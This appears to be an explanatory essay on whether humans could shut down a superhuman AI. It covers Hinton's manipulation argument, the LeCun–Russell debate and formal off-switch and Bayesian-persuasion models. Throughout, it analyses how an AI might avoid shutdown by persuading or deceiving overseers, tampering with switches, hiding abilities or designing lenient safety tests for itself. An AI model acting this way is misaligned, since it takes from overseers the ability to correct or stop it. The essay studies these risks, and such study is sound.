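# Could people switch off a superhuman AI, or would it talk them out of it?

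## The question, Hinton's answer and the terms needed

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has warned that AI systems may become more intelligent than people and take control from them. A common reply is that people could turn such a system off. In July 2025, Kate McCann asked him on a podcast, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), whether we couldn't just "turn it off at the wall".

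Hinton told her it was "the obvious sensible question". He credited Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with suggesting a big button that turns everything off, then gave two reasons to doubt it would save us. An AI more intelligent than people would talk to whoever was in charge of the button and convince them that pressing it would have terrible consequences. It might also be able to interfere with the mechanism the button sets off. Two years earlier he had given the New Statesman a different reason: by the time anyone wanted to turn the machine off, people would depend on it completely.

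The switch-off reply is the claim that humans can stop a superior AI by turning it off or by never giving it power. The manipulation rejoinder is the claim that such an AI would persuade people not to stop it, or to give it power. Hinton's other two answers, interference and dependence, are separate from the rejoinder, and evidence for one of the three is seldom evidence for the others.

### Persuasion, interference and dependence

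Hinton's most frequent answer is persuasion. In May 2023, shortly after he left Google, he told a conference at MIT that AI systems would have learned how to manipulate people from "all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever wrote", Fortune reported. (Machiavelli wrote *The Prince*, a Renaissance handbook on gaining and keeping power.) Hinton added that systems that could not pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers". That October, Scott Pelley asked him on television what he would say to someone who proposed to "just turn them off". Hinton again answered that the systems would manipulate people, having learned how from novels and Machiavelli (CBS News, *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023).

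By 2025 Hinton was using a different comparison, warning that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy (Egan, 2025, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). In September 2026 he told CNN that a kill switch would not work "in the long run", because a superintelligent system would be able to persuade the people in charge of it (reported in Business Today, *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say*).

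There are two arguments here, one about what the system has read and one about how far its intelligence exceeds ours. The first can apply without the second, since today's chatbots have already learned from an enormous library but are not to us as adults are to toddlers. On the podcast Hinton relied on the gap in intelligence. He said an AI much more intelligent than people could wipe them out just by talking to them, and he offered the invasion of the US Capitol as a parallel. In his account, Donald Trump brought it about without going there, by talking to people. The example shows speech moving a crowd to drastic action, but that crowd was made up of Trump's own supporters, and someone whose job is to guard a switch may be harder to persuade.

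Hinton also said on One Decision in 2025 that AI systems were already "about as persuasive as a person", and he expected them to become much more so.

Interference concerns the machinery, and it would work even if the guard could not be corrupted. Hinton argued on One Decision that a superior AI would by then be allocating jobs to data centres, and that people would not understand what it was doing. Shutdown avoidance means any behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its being turned off or replaced, including tampering with a switch or talking someone out of using one.

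The big button is a figure of speech. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies could turn off individual servers, but that no such button exists because a strong AI system runs across many computers. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, describes a kill switch as the ability to interrupt what an AI agent is doing. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an AFP report from September 2026, he explained that whoever deployed the agent can do that by denying it computing power. He said it would be harder if someone used AI to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, because people would have to stop every copy at once, device by device. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales makes a similar distinction. He considers an emergency shutdown possible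 in theory and in practice for a centralised system wholly under its operator's control, but much harder once people have given AI programs permission to act on other software, files and machines. Even if a system doesn't resist, then, how hard it is to shut down depends largely on how widely people have let it spread.

Dependence could also keep an AI running without any resistance from it. When the New Statesman interviewer asked whether we couldn't turn off a machine that threatened us, Hinton replied, "No, you can't. You will be completely dependent on it by then." A clear-headed guard with a working switch might still decline to use it because of what else would stop. Papernot made a similar point three years later. As institutions automate more of daily life with AI, cutting the computing power also halts their legitimate work, and he called the costs of doing so "enormous". "Completely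 dependent" is a stronger claim, though, because people sometimes accept enormous losses to end a danger, provided they recognise it in time.

Hinton told the New Statesman that he was "not confident about any of these conclusions", but was confident there was "not nothing to worry about". His interviewer objected that nobody knows whether AI models have the motives he was attributing to them. Hinton agreed that the motives of existing systems, if they have any, are unknown, but he expected future systems to seek more control as a means to whatever goals people set them. In August 2026 he spoke to reporters after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked into other systems. Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton did not believe people could keep control of AI simply by outthinking it, but Hinton also said that "we're still in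 control". His doubts about the switch therefore concern future systems, and he can grant that an operator today is able to turn a chatbot off.

### Turing's remark of 1951

The idea of cutting the power to an intelligent machine is almost as old as the digital computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, mentioned it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. Turing (1951) asked where it would leave us if a machine, as he supposed it might, came to think more intelligently than we do. He said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humankind would be humbled.

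Turing claimed very little in this remark. With the words "even if we could", he conceded the possibility only for the sake of argument. He did not assert that turning off the power would work, or explain who would do it or how they would recognise a strategic moment. Nor did he suggest that a machine might resist or plead. He was interested in the blow to human pride, which he compared to being overtaken by the pig or the rat. He thought the danger was remote, though not astronomically so, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. His main aim in the talk was to defend the view that it is reasonable to describe digital computers as brains. The talk was one of a series of five by computing pioneers, and Turing's broadcasts survive only as transcripts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

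In another talk from about the same time, Turing went further and said that at some stage we should have to expect the machines to take control. He imagined the machines sharpening their wits by talking to one another. He doesn't suggest in either passage that a machine might persuade a person not to switch it off, so both are weak evidence for either side of the present argument.

### How a language model learns

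Hinton's line about novels and Machiavelli refers to how developers build a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They train it in two stages, and the chatbots the public uses have been through both. Developers start with a neural network, a large set of simulated neurons joined by connections of adjustable strength. They feed it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A learning procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word and slightly changes each connection strength, so that the network would have given that word a higher probability. After repeating this over a vast body of writing, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. It has "read" Machiavelli in the sense that his sentences were among those it learned to predict. CBS News recorded Hinton saying that a system must understand sentences to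 predict their next words really accurately. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers train the network further on examples of good responses. They also have it produce responses, which people, other AI models or automatic checks score, and they adjust the connections to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### Overseers, persuasion and manipulation

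An overseer is a person with the authority and the means to stop an AI system or to limit what it can do. An engineer without the authority or a minister without the means is not an overseer. Who holds the role is partly a political decision. In September 2026 a US senator tried to fast-track a bill that would have let the government shut down any AI system that looked dangerous, but a single objection from a fellow Republican stopped it, as The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reported.

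The second form of the switch-off reply is refusal to empower, which means withholding access, tools or authority from an AI system so that there is nothing dangerous to turn off. David Barber, who directed the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at University College London, made a version of this argument to the New Statesman in 2023, saying of the feared scenarios that "we don't give these systems the agency they would need". Barber was describing the systems of that year, and the amount of agency people give to AI can change. Hinton's remark about levers also addresses this weakness. If a system can get people to act for it, withholding the levers helps only as long as the people who hold them keep refusing.

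Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving someone or exploiting a weakness in their judgement. Offering candy to a three-year-old is manipulation because it exploits the child's inability to weigh a sweet against anything else. A large bribe to an adult who fully understands the offer is corrupt persuasion, but it need not involve deceit or any failure of judgement, and the same is true of blackmail with a true secret.

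Hinton tends to use "manipulate" and "persuade" interchangeably, but the difference affects what he is arguing. On One Decision, he imagined the AI warning the people at the button that terrible things will happen if they press it. In a society that had come to depend on the AI, the warning might be true. An overseer who held back because of it would have been persuaded without being manipulated, and might even have decided correctly. If the warning were false, the same words would be manipulation. The manipulation rejoinder covers both cases despite its name, but training overseers to spot lies would help only when the warning is false.

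### How to read a persuasion experiment

Researchers measure persuasion with randomised experiments. Suppose that 2,000 people rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that their government should build more railways. A computer assigns each of these persuadees (the people whom the persuader tries to move) at random to one of two groups. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for railways. The other, the control group, talks with the same chatbot for the same length of time about something unrelated, such as cooking. Then everyone rates the statement again. If the average is now 58 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the persuasive effect is

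58 − 50 = 8 percentage points.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, politics, stubbornness and anything else that might matter, including traits the researchers didn't think to measure. The control group also has a conversation, so subtracting its average removes changes that would have happened anyway. People often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice, and a few pleasant minutes with a chatbot may make them more agreeable in general. Chance still leaves some uncertainty. If the ratings in each group of 1,000 have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000), or about 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5.8 to 10.2.

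The same subtraction works for behaviour. If 30% of the persuadees in one group sign a petition and 22% of the control group do, the effect is again 8 percentage points. A newspaper could also correctly report this as a 36% increase in signatures, so it helps to check which figure a headline uses. The measured effect can also depend on what the control group does. An experiment that compares a chatbot with no conversation may show a larger effect than one that compares it with a chat about cooking, even if the arguments are identical.

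Testing a claim like Hinton's, that AI is about as persuasive as a person, requires another group of people who talk with human persuaders. The result depends heavily on who those persuaders are, because a stranger recruited online is much easier to match than someone who persuades for a living. It also depends on when researchers ask people for their views. A change of opinion measured a minute after the conversation may fade within weeks, so researchers need a follow-up survey to find out whether it lasts.

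The effect is an average, so eight points could mean that every persuadee moved by eight, or that one in ten moved by eighty and the rest didn't move. The difference matters for an overseer making a yes-or-no decision, because a shift of eight points would change the decision only if the overseer was already close to the threshold, while a shift of eighty would change almost anyone's.

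## What the reply and the rejoinder each have to assume

"Turn it off" can mean several things. If a bank uses an AI system to handle payments, it could cut the system's power while it is running. It could instead never connect the system to the payment network, so that staff can only type in questions and read the answers. Or it could connect the system but withhold authority, so that a clerk decides whether to release each payment the AI prepares. People cut the power in an emergency. The other two options are ways of refusing to empower the AI, and they depend on people continuing to say no on ordinary days, when nothing seems wrong.

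### The reply and its defenders

Eric Schmidt has defended the emergency version for years. In December 2024 he told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). When George Stephanopoulos suggested that so capable a system might counter an attempt to unplug it, Schmidt replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", as Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* reported. He didn't say what that person would do if the system started talking to them.

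Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is more confident. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him telling a press event in Paris that AI will still run on "a data center somewhere with an off switch". He gave a fuller defence in 2019, in a public exchange of comments preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that however intelligent a machine is, its size and its needs leave it open to physical attack, and that the attacker needn't be clever, since even a virus can kill a person. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the more intelligent side must always win a fight, but it doesn't address Hinton's concern, because he expects the AI to talk people out of fighting.

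Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has made the strongest case for refusal. He argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that without human cooperation even a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". To improve itself, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure that feeds them and robotic parts to act on the world, and people would have to work to give it control of all these. His advice about a malevolent computer that is always on and tamper-proof was "Don't build one." LeCun said much the same in Paris: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

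The emergency version depends on several assumptions. The first is that somebody notices the danger in time. Schmidt raised this point when he replied to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?", and then whether they wouldn't turn the computers off (quoted by Michael Shermer in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, 2017). Whoever notices it must also have a switch that works and the authority to use it, and must accept what would be lost by using it. They must also remain willing after hearing whatever the system has to say. The manipulation rejoinder is an objection to only this last assumption.

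A switch could fail without any persuasion if the system had copied itself to machines the switch doesn't reach, or had hidden its abilities so that nobody saw a reason to act. Hinton told the New Statesman that AI systems with any sense won't let people know how much smarter they are. Hiding an ability is a kind of deception, but it doesn't require the system to change the mind of anyone who has already decided to stop it.

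### The rejoinder as five premises

Spelled out, the manipulation rejoinder needs all of the following to be true:

1. The system has a reason to avoid shutdown.
2. It can communicate with an overseer.
3. It is skilled enough at persuasion.
4. The overseer acts on what it says, against their own interest or duty.
5. Nobody else stops it.

Sceptics point out that the probability of such a chain falls quickly. Shermer quotes Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering, who in 2014 listed a series of ifs, from building human-equivalent AI to "if we fail to pull the plug", and judged the outcome improbable. If each of the five premises above had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But the premises aren't independent. A large enough jump in ability could make several of them true together, since a very capable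 system might find its own way to reach an overseer, persuade that person and then deal with everyone else. Winfield's last if has the same weakness, because Hinton claims that people become more likely to fail to pull the plug once the earlier ifs have come true.

### Why a machine might have a reason to stay on

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argues that almost any goal gives an AI such a reason. A robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", he said, so it has a reason to protect itself even if nobody programmed one in. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Hinton gave One Decision a more everyday example of an intermediate goal. An AI told to get from Britain to North America can work out for itself that it should get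 to an airport.

In his exchange with LeCun, Russell put the argument in terms of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action changes its situation with some probability, and certain situations carry a reward. Russell's robot gets a reward, set here at 1, only for fetching coffee. If p is the probability that a human switches the robot off before it gets the coffee, a robot that leaves the human alone has an expected reward of 1 − p. Russell also gave the robot a button that switches off the human, and pressing it raises the expected reward to 1. Since 1 is more than 1 − p whenever p is above zero, the optimal robot presses the button even if p is one in a million, and the calculation doesn't assume that the robot feels fear or loves power.

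Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who sided with LeCun, objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If retaliation would ruin the errand with probability q, pressing the button gives 1 − q, and the robot should press it only when q is smaller than p. LeCun objected that any sane designer would add a safeguard. A penalty c for disabling a human lowers the result to 1 − c, so a penalty of 0.02 would deter a robot that faces a 1% chance of shutdown. Both objections work against the toy model. Russell worries about the penalties that designers don't think of, and Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective.

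Persuasion is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot can plead with the human and has a chance s of changing their mind. For any s above zero, its expected reward is then 1 − p(1 − s), which is higher than the 1 − p it would expect without pleading. A penalty for disabling people doesn't cover pleading, and people are less likely to retaliate against a plea than against an attack. Designers can't simply penalise talking either, because the machine's job is to talk.

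Russell's robot pursues a single goal perfectly, but current systems need not be like that. In 2023 the New Statesman quoted the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that AI "doesn't have goals". Zador and LeCun argued more carefully in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence is a means of reaching goals but doesn't supply them, and that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. A language model's training rewards good predictions and then good answers or completed tasks, which doesn't obviously give it a lasting goal either. Once a chatbot has finished explaining railway policy, it has no remaining task that a shutdown would interrupt.

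LeCun said as much about the robot: "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears." But that concedes Russell's point for as long as the errand lasts, and people can set errands that take weeks or never end. A commenter, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market. LeCun thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell answered that Facebook, whose platform reached billions of people, had maximised clicks, and that this turned out to be the wrong objective. The company had already dropped it, as LeCun had pointed out. Facebook's case shows that clever people do choose bad objectives, though here they were able to replace one.

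LeCun's confidence also depended on a kind of machine that the leading companies have not built. In 2019 he expected people to be able to modify an AI's objective directly. In a later talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and said that large language models depend on fine-tuning instead. The argument from natural selection is also weaker for language models. They never evolved, but they learn from the writing of creatures that did, including many stories in which a machine resists shutdown. A model could produce a moving plea for its life by continuing that pattern, with no lasting goal behind it. The rejoinder would hold equally well whether the plea came from such a pattern or from a goal.

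Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a review on his site TurnTrout that "confusion hangs thick in the air" throughout the exchange. He thought the two sides should have been debating how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given the objectives an AI might have, or how likely a system is to learn to seek power. These probabilities can differ, because Russell's calculation concerns an optimal agent and training may produce a system that is far from optimal for any goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems learn to avoid shutdown.

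### Reaching and persuading the overseer

The premise about communication fails if nobody is listening. The system can't argue with an automatic cut-off, or with an engineer who never reads its output and must stop it whenever an outside meter passes a set level. But whoever wrote the rule can suspend it, messages can still reach the overseer through colleagues or customers, and an AI that nobody ever listens to isn't much use. The relevant evidence is how companies actually arrange a shutdown. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September 2026 that most AI labs have ways to shut their systems down and that the law may need to require them. The same month, Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported that experts were considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. It is hard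 to say whom the system would have to persuade until someone settles who makes that decision.

The premise about skill would be false if even the best possible argument moved a determined adult only slightly more than a good human argument does. Hinton's comparison with bribing a toddler assumes there is no such limit. Pinker doubts that kind of reasoning in general. He described intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, each dependent on knowledge acquired by dealing with the world, and said that computers may never take up some human pursuits, such as charming a mate. That was a fair description of AI in 2019, but it is a weaker objection to chatbots, which learn from human conversation and whose answers people score. Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders can test the premise about skill only for existing systems, but if the persuasive effect stopped growing as models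 improved, that would count against Hinton.

Even a very persuasive system might fail with an overseer who has something to lose. People who shift eight points on a question about railways give up nothing, while someone who ignores an alarm may be risking their job or their life. The premise is false if resistance rises with the stakes, or if training and clear rules keep overseers to their duty. The relevant evidence includes experiments in which the people being persuaded stand to lose something, and studies that put people in the overseer's position. An overseer who heeds a true warning from the system is a harder case, because the system may have persuaded them to break a rule to press first and ask later without persuading them to act against their interest.

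How many people the system must persuade depends on how many overseers it takes to shut it down. Suppose that any one of five overseers can stop the system alone, and that it has a 90% chance of persuading each of them not to. If their decisions are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of persuading all five. If a shutdown requires all five to agree, the system needs to persuade only one, and it almost certainly will. Real overseers talk to one another, so an argument that persuades one may spread to the others, and so may a warning about it.

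The "somebody else" could also be a machine. LeCun proposed building a second AI solely to neutralise a dangerous one. He claimed that it would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He offered no further evidence for this, and a general system wouldn't have to beat its guard if it could persuade people to switch the guard off. Hinton accepts part of the idea. On One Decision, he said the only hope was for the people with the most resources to build powerful, benevolent AIs that keep the malicious ones under control. He also said that nobody yet knows how to make an AI benevolent, so he regards this as research still to be done.

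### Why people might grant power without being manipulated

Refusing to give an AI power looks safer than relying on an emergency switch because people act before the system can do any harm. But the refusal fails if any one person who can reverse it gives in. If twenty bank employees can each give an AI access to the payment network, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to its requests, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, again assuming they decide independently. The bank can reduce the risk by requiring several signatures.

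People may stop checking an AI without being asked to, and without anyone lying to them or exploiting a weakness in their judgement. Suppose the clerk has released thousands of the AI's payments without finding a mistake, and her manager concludes that checking them is a waste of money. A rival bank has already stopped checking and now moves payments faster. Both managers might prefer that every bank keep its clerks, but each saves money by letting the AI release payments itself, whatever the other bank does.

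Pinker finds it absurd that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would be "so idiotic" as to give it control without testing how it works. The manager did test the AI, though, and it passed. Pinker also points out that in advanced societies, rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since the first half of the twentieth century. But by his own account, governments and engineers achieved this by learning from accident statistics, which works only for accidents that leave people able to correct the mistake.

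Several participants in the 2019 exchange expected ordinary incentives to outweigh caution. Mallah spoke of strong economic pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Bengio worried that a single person might release a dangerous system through stupidity or greed. Russell said of Facebook's platform that "we cannot switch it off", but he attributed this to its operating inside a corporation built to maximise profit and did not suggest that the platform had persuaded anyone.

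Countries face the same pressure as banks. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline referred to the superintelligences "created in the US", and a country that stops its own AI doesn't stop anyone else's. Hinton sees no chance that people will stop developing AI, because he thinks its usefulness alone is enough to keep them going. He said on One Decision that nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, whereas AI will do wonderful things in healthcare and education. Once people rely on AI, taking power away from it is harder than it would have been not to give it that power. In the AFP report carried by NDTV, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, called growing dependence a more concrete risk than an AI with a will of its own.

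All this supports the worry that people will lose control of AI, but it isn't evidence for the manipulation rejoinder. The manager would have removed the clerk even if the bank's AI had no reason to avoid shutdown and no skill at persuasion. One way to tell whether manipulation caused a loss of control is to ask whether people would have granted the AI the same power if it had never mentioned the subject. If they would, training overseers to resist manipulation won't help, and the remedy has to change the incentives, for instance by legally requiring every bank to keep its clerks. The hardest cases to classify will be those in which the manager asks the AI whether she still needs the clerk.

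## What formal models say about persuading the person at the switch

Russell's coffee robot disables the human because it is certain of its goal, so a shutdown can only get in the way. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), models a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. Each outcome is worth the same to the robot as to the human. The robot has three options: it can act at once, bypassing the human; it can switch itself off, which is worth 0; or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait while she decides whether to let it go ahead or switch it off.

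### The off-switch game

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving its switch alone, because it learns from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

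Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot 95% sure the action was good would not defer to anyone who erred more than 5% of the time.

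Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. Hinton's comparison with candy puts all of humanity in the toddler's position. If he is right about the gap in intelligence, even a machine that wants only what is good for us might have reason to bypass us. But in the game, whether the machine defers depends on how sure it is of what people want, and a machine far more intelligent than people could still be unsure of that.

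Designers could keep a robot deferential by making it less sure of itself, but only up to a point. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted was less useful to its owner, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game does not model conversation, but its first option covers any way of preventing a shutdown, including talking the human out of it. A robot that shares her interests has no reason to mislead her if she judges well. But if she errs half the time, waiting is worth only 1 in the example, while talking her into approving would be worth 2. Persuading the overseer can therefore be the best policy even for a machine that places no value on its own survival, if it expects her to err often enough.

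### Why a helpful machine might still not wait

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions whether the original guarantee would hold in practice. Neth imagines an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. That advantage of 0.5 disappears if about 1.2% of her answers are wrong.

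That figure depends on how Neth models error. In his model, Alice is as likely to give the wrong answer about a hotel she would love as about one she hardly cares about. The error-prone human in the original paper makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and Rob would lose less from those. But Neth's broader point doesn't depend on the exact figure. A sufficiently confident machine will expect to do better by not asking, however small the chance of a misleading answer.

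Neth accepts that a machine may overrule people who are likely to be wrong, but only if it started with sensible beliefs about what people want. Making machines uncertain about what people want appealed to designers because they couldn't write down the right goal, and he presumes that the right starting beliefs are equally hard to write down. Uncertainty is also essential in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where a machine that is certain about what an imperfectly rational human wants will disable its switch.

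Neth also mentions in passing that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. An AI that did this to its overseer could leave the switch working, since she would no longer want to use it.

The guarantee can fail even with a perfectly rational human if the AI knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, their average payoff is at most 1. If it runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, which could crash a computer running the old version, the average rises to 1.75.

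Communication solves this problem if the assistant can report everything it has seen, because it can then leave every decision to the human without lowering the payoff. Garber and colleagues found that when the set of messages is limited, adding just one can change the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. This doesn't hurt the human if both play as well as possible, because more communication then never lowers the payoff. But if she fails to consider what the assistant's request for permission reveals, giving her more information can make both of them worse off, so even an assistant that wanted only to help her could have a reason to withhold information.

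These assistants all share the human's interests, and the problem is worse when a machine has rewards of its own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulated learner that could disable a supervisor who interrupted its reward. Once its reward for serving her requests fell below about 82% of the reward from its own pursuits, it did better by disabling her. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves more generally that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so.

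### Persuading a rational overseer

The manipulation rejoinder concerns an AI that has its own reason to stay on. Economists have studied conflicts in which one party wants a particular decision regardless of the truth, and the other wants to decide correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds. The judge is "Bayesian", meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

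With an AI in the prosecutor's place, suppose its overseer thinks it is safe with probability 0.3 and will leave it on only if her estimate rises to at least 0.5. If she learns nothing, she switches it off. If a test always revealed the truth, she would leave it on 30% of the time.

The AI can raise its chance of being left on by choosing a less accurate test. Imagine 1,000 systems like this one, of which 300 are safe. The test passes all 300 safe systems and 300 of the 700 unsafe ones. A system that passes is therefore safe with probability 300/600 = 0.5, which just meets the overseer's standard. She leaves on the 600 systems that pass, or 60%, although she knows that 70% are unsafe and knows exactly how the test works.

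No other test would keep more of them on. A rational overseer's beliefs, averaged over everything she might learn, must equal the belief she started with. If she expected to become more confident on average, she ought to be more confident already. Call her starting belief p, her standard t and the probability that she leaves the system on K. Whenever she leaves it on, her belief is at least t, and the rest of the time it can't be lower than zero. So

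p ≥ K × t, and therefore K ≤ p/t.

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the limit is 60%. Raising t to 0.9 cuts it to 33%. The number of unsafe systems left running falls by a larger proportion, from 300 in 1,000 to about 33, while all 300 safe systems still run.

The right standard depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If leaving an unsafe system on is nine times as bad as switching off a safe one, the overseer should require a probability of 0.9 that the system is safe. If it is 999 times as bad, she should require 0.999, and the limit becomes 30.03%. This counts against the rejoinder where the stakes are highest, because the AI would gain almost nothing over an honest test. But the limit also depends on her starting belief. If years of good service have already raised her probability that the system is safe to 0.95, she will leave it on at a standard of 0.9 even if it tells her nothing.

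These results assume a rational overseer and a sender committed to its scheme. The AI must choose the test openly and let the overseer see the result, whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of drug companies, which must submit the design of a trial to the regulator before they run it. An AI that helped design its own safety tests might be in a similar position, unless it could hide or fake a bad result. Even then, p/t would remain the most that any sender could achieve with a rational overseer, because Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can. Their model also excludes bribes and threats, which change the consequences of a decision for the overseer and not just what she believes.

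The AI must also estimate her standard correctly. A test designed to bring her to exactly 0.5 fails every time if she requires 0.6. Similarly, Robertson found that a prosecutor can't persuade a loss-averse judge, who gives losses more weight than equal gains, if he underestimates how loss-averse she is. Overseers might therefore benefit from keeping their exact standard secret.

The rigged test doesn't harm the overseer in the first example. Without it she would wrongly switch off 300 safe systems, and with it she instead leaves 300 unsafe ones on, which is an equally bad mistake under a standard of 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, they are probably not fully rational.

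### When talk costs nothing

An AI that just types "I am safe" hasn't committed itself to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed messages of this kind in 1982. Economists call them cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and can say anything. According to *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023), cheap talk is arguably a more natural model of strategic communication than one that assumes commitment, since a sender often can't credibly commit to a policy of disclosure.

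Suppose the overseer knows that the AI wants to stay on whether or not it is safe. If typing "I am safe" made her more likely to leave it on, unsafe systems would type it as readily as safe ones. She would therefore learn nothing from the message, still think the system safe with probability 0.3, and switch it off. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a game in which every type of sender wants the same response. It also shows that messages can carry some information again if one type loses slightly more by sending them than another. For example, an AI's offer to let inspectors examine its inner workings could be informative if a safe system would lose less by it than an unsafe one.

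In what economists call a babbling equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing from the messages and acts on what she believed beforehand. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that such an equilibrium always exists. In that equilibrium, an overseer who already trusted the system would leave it on.

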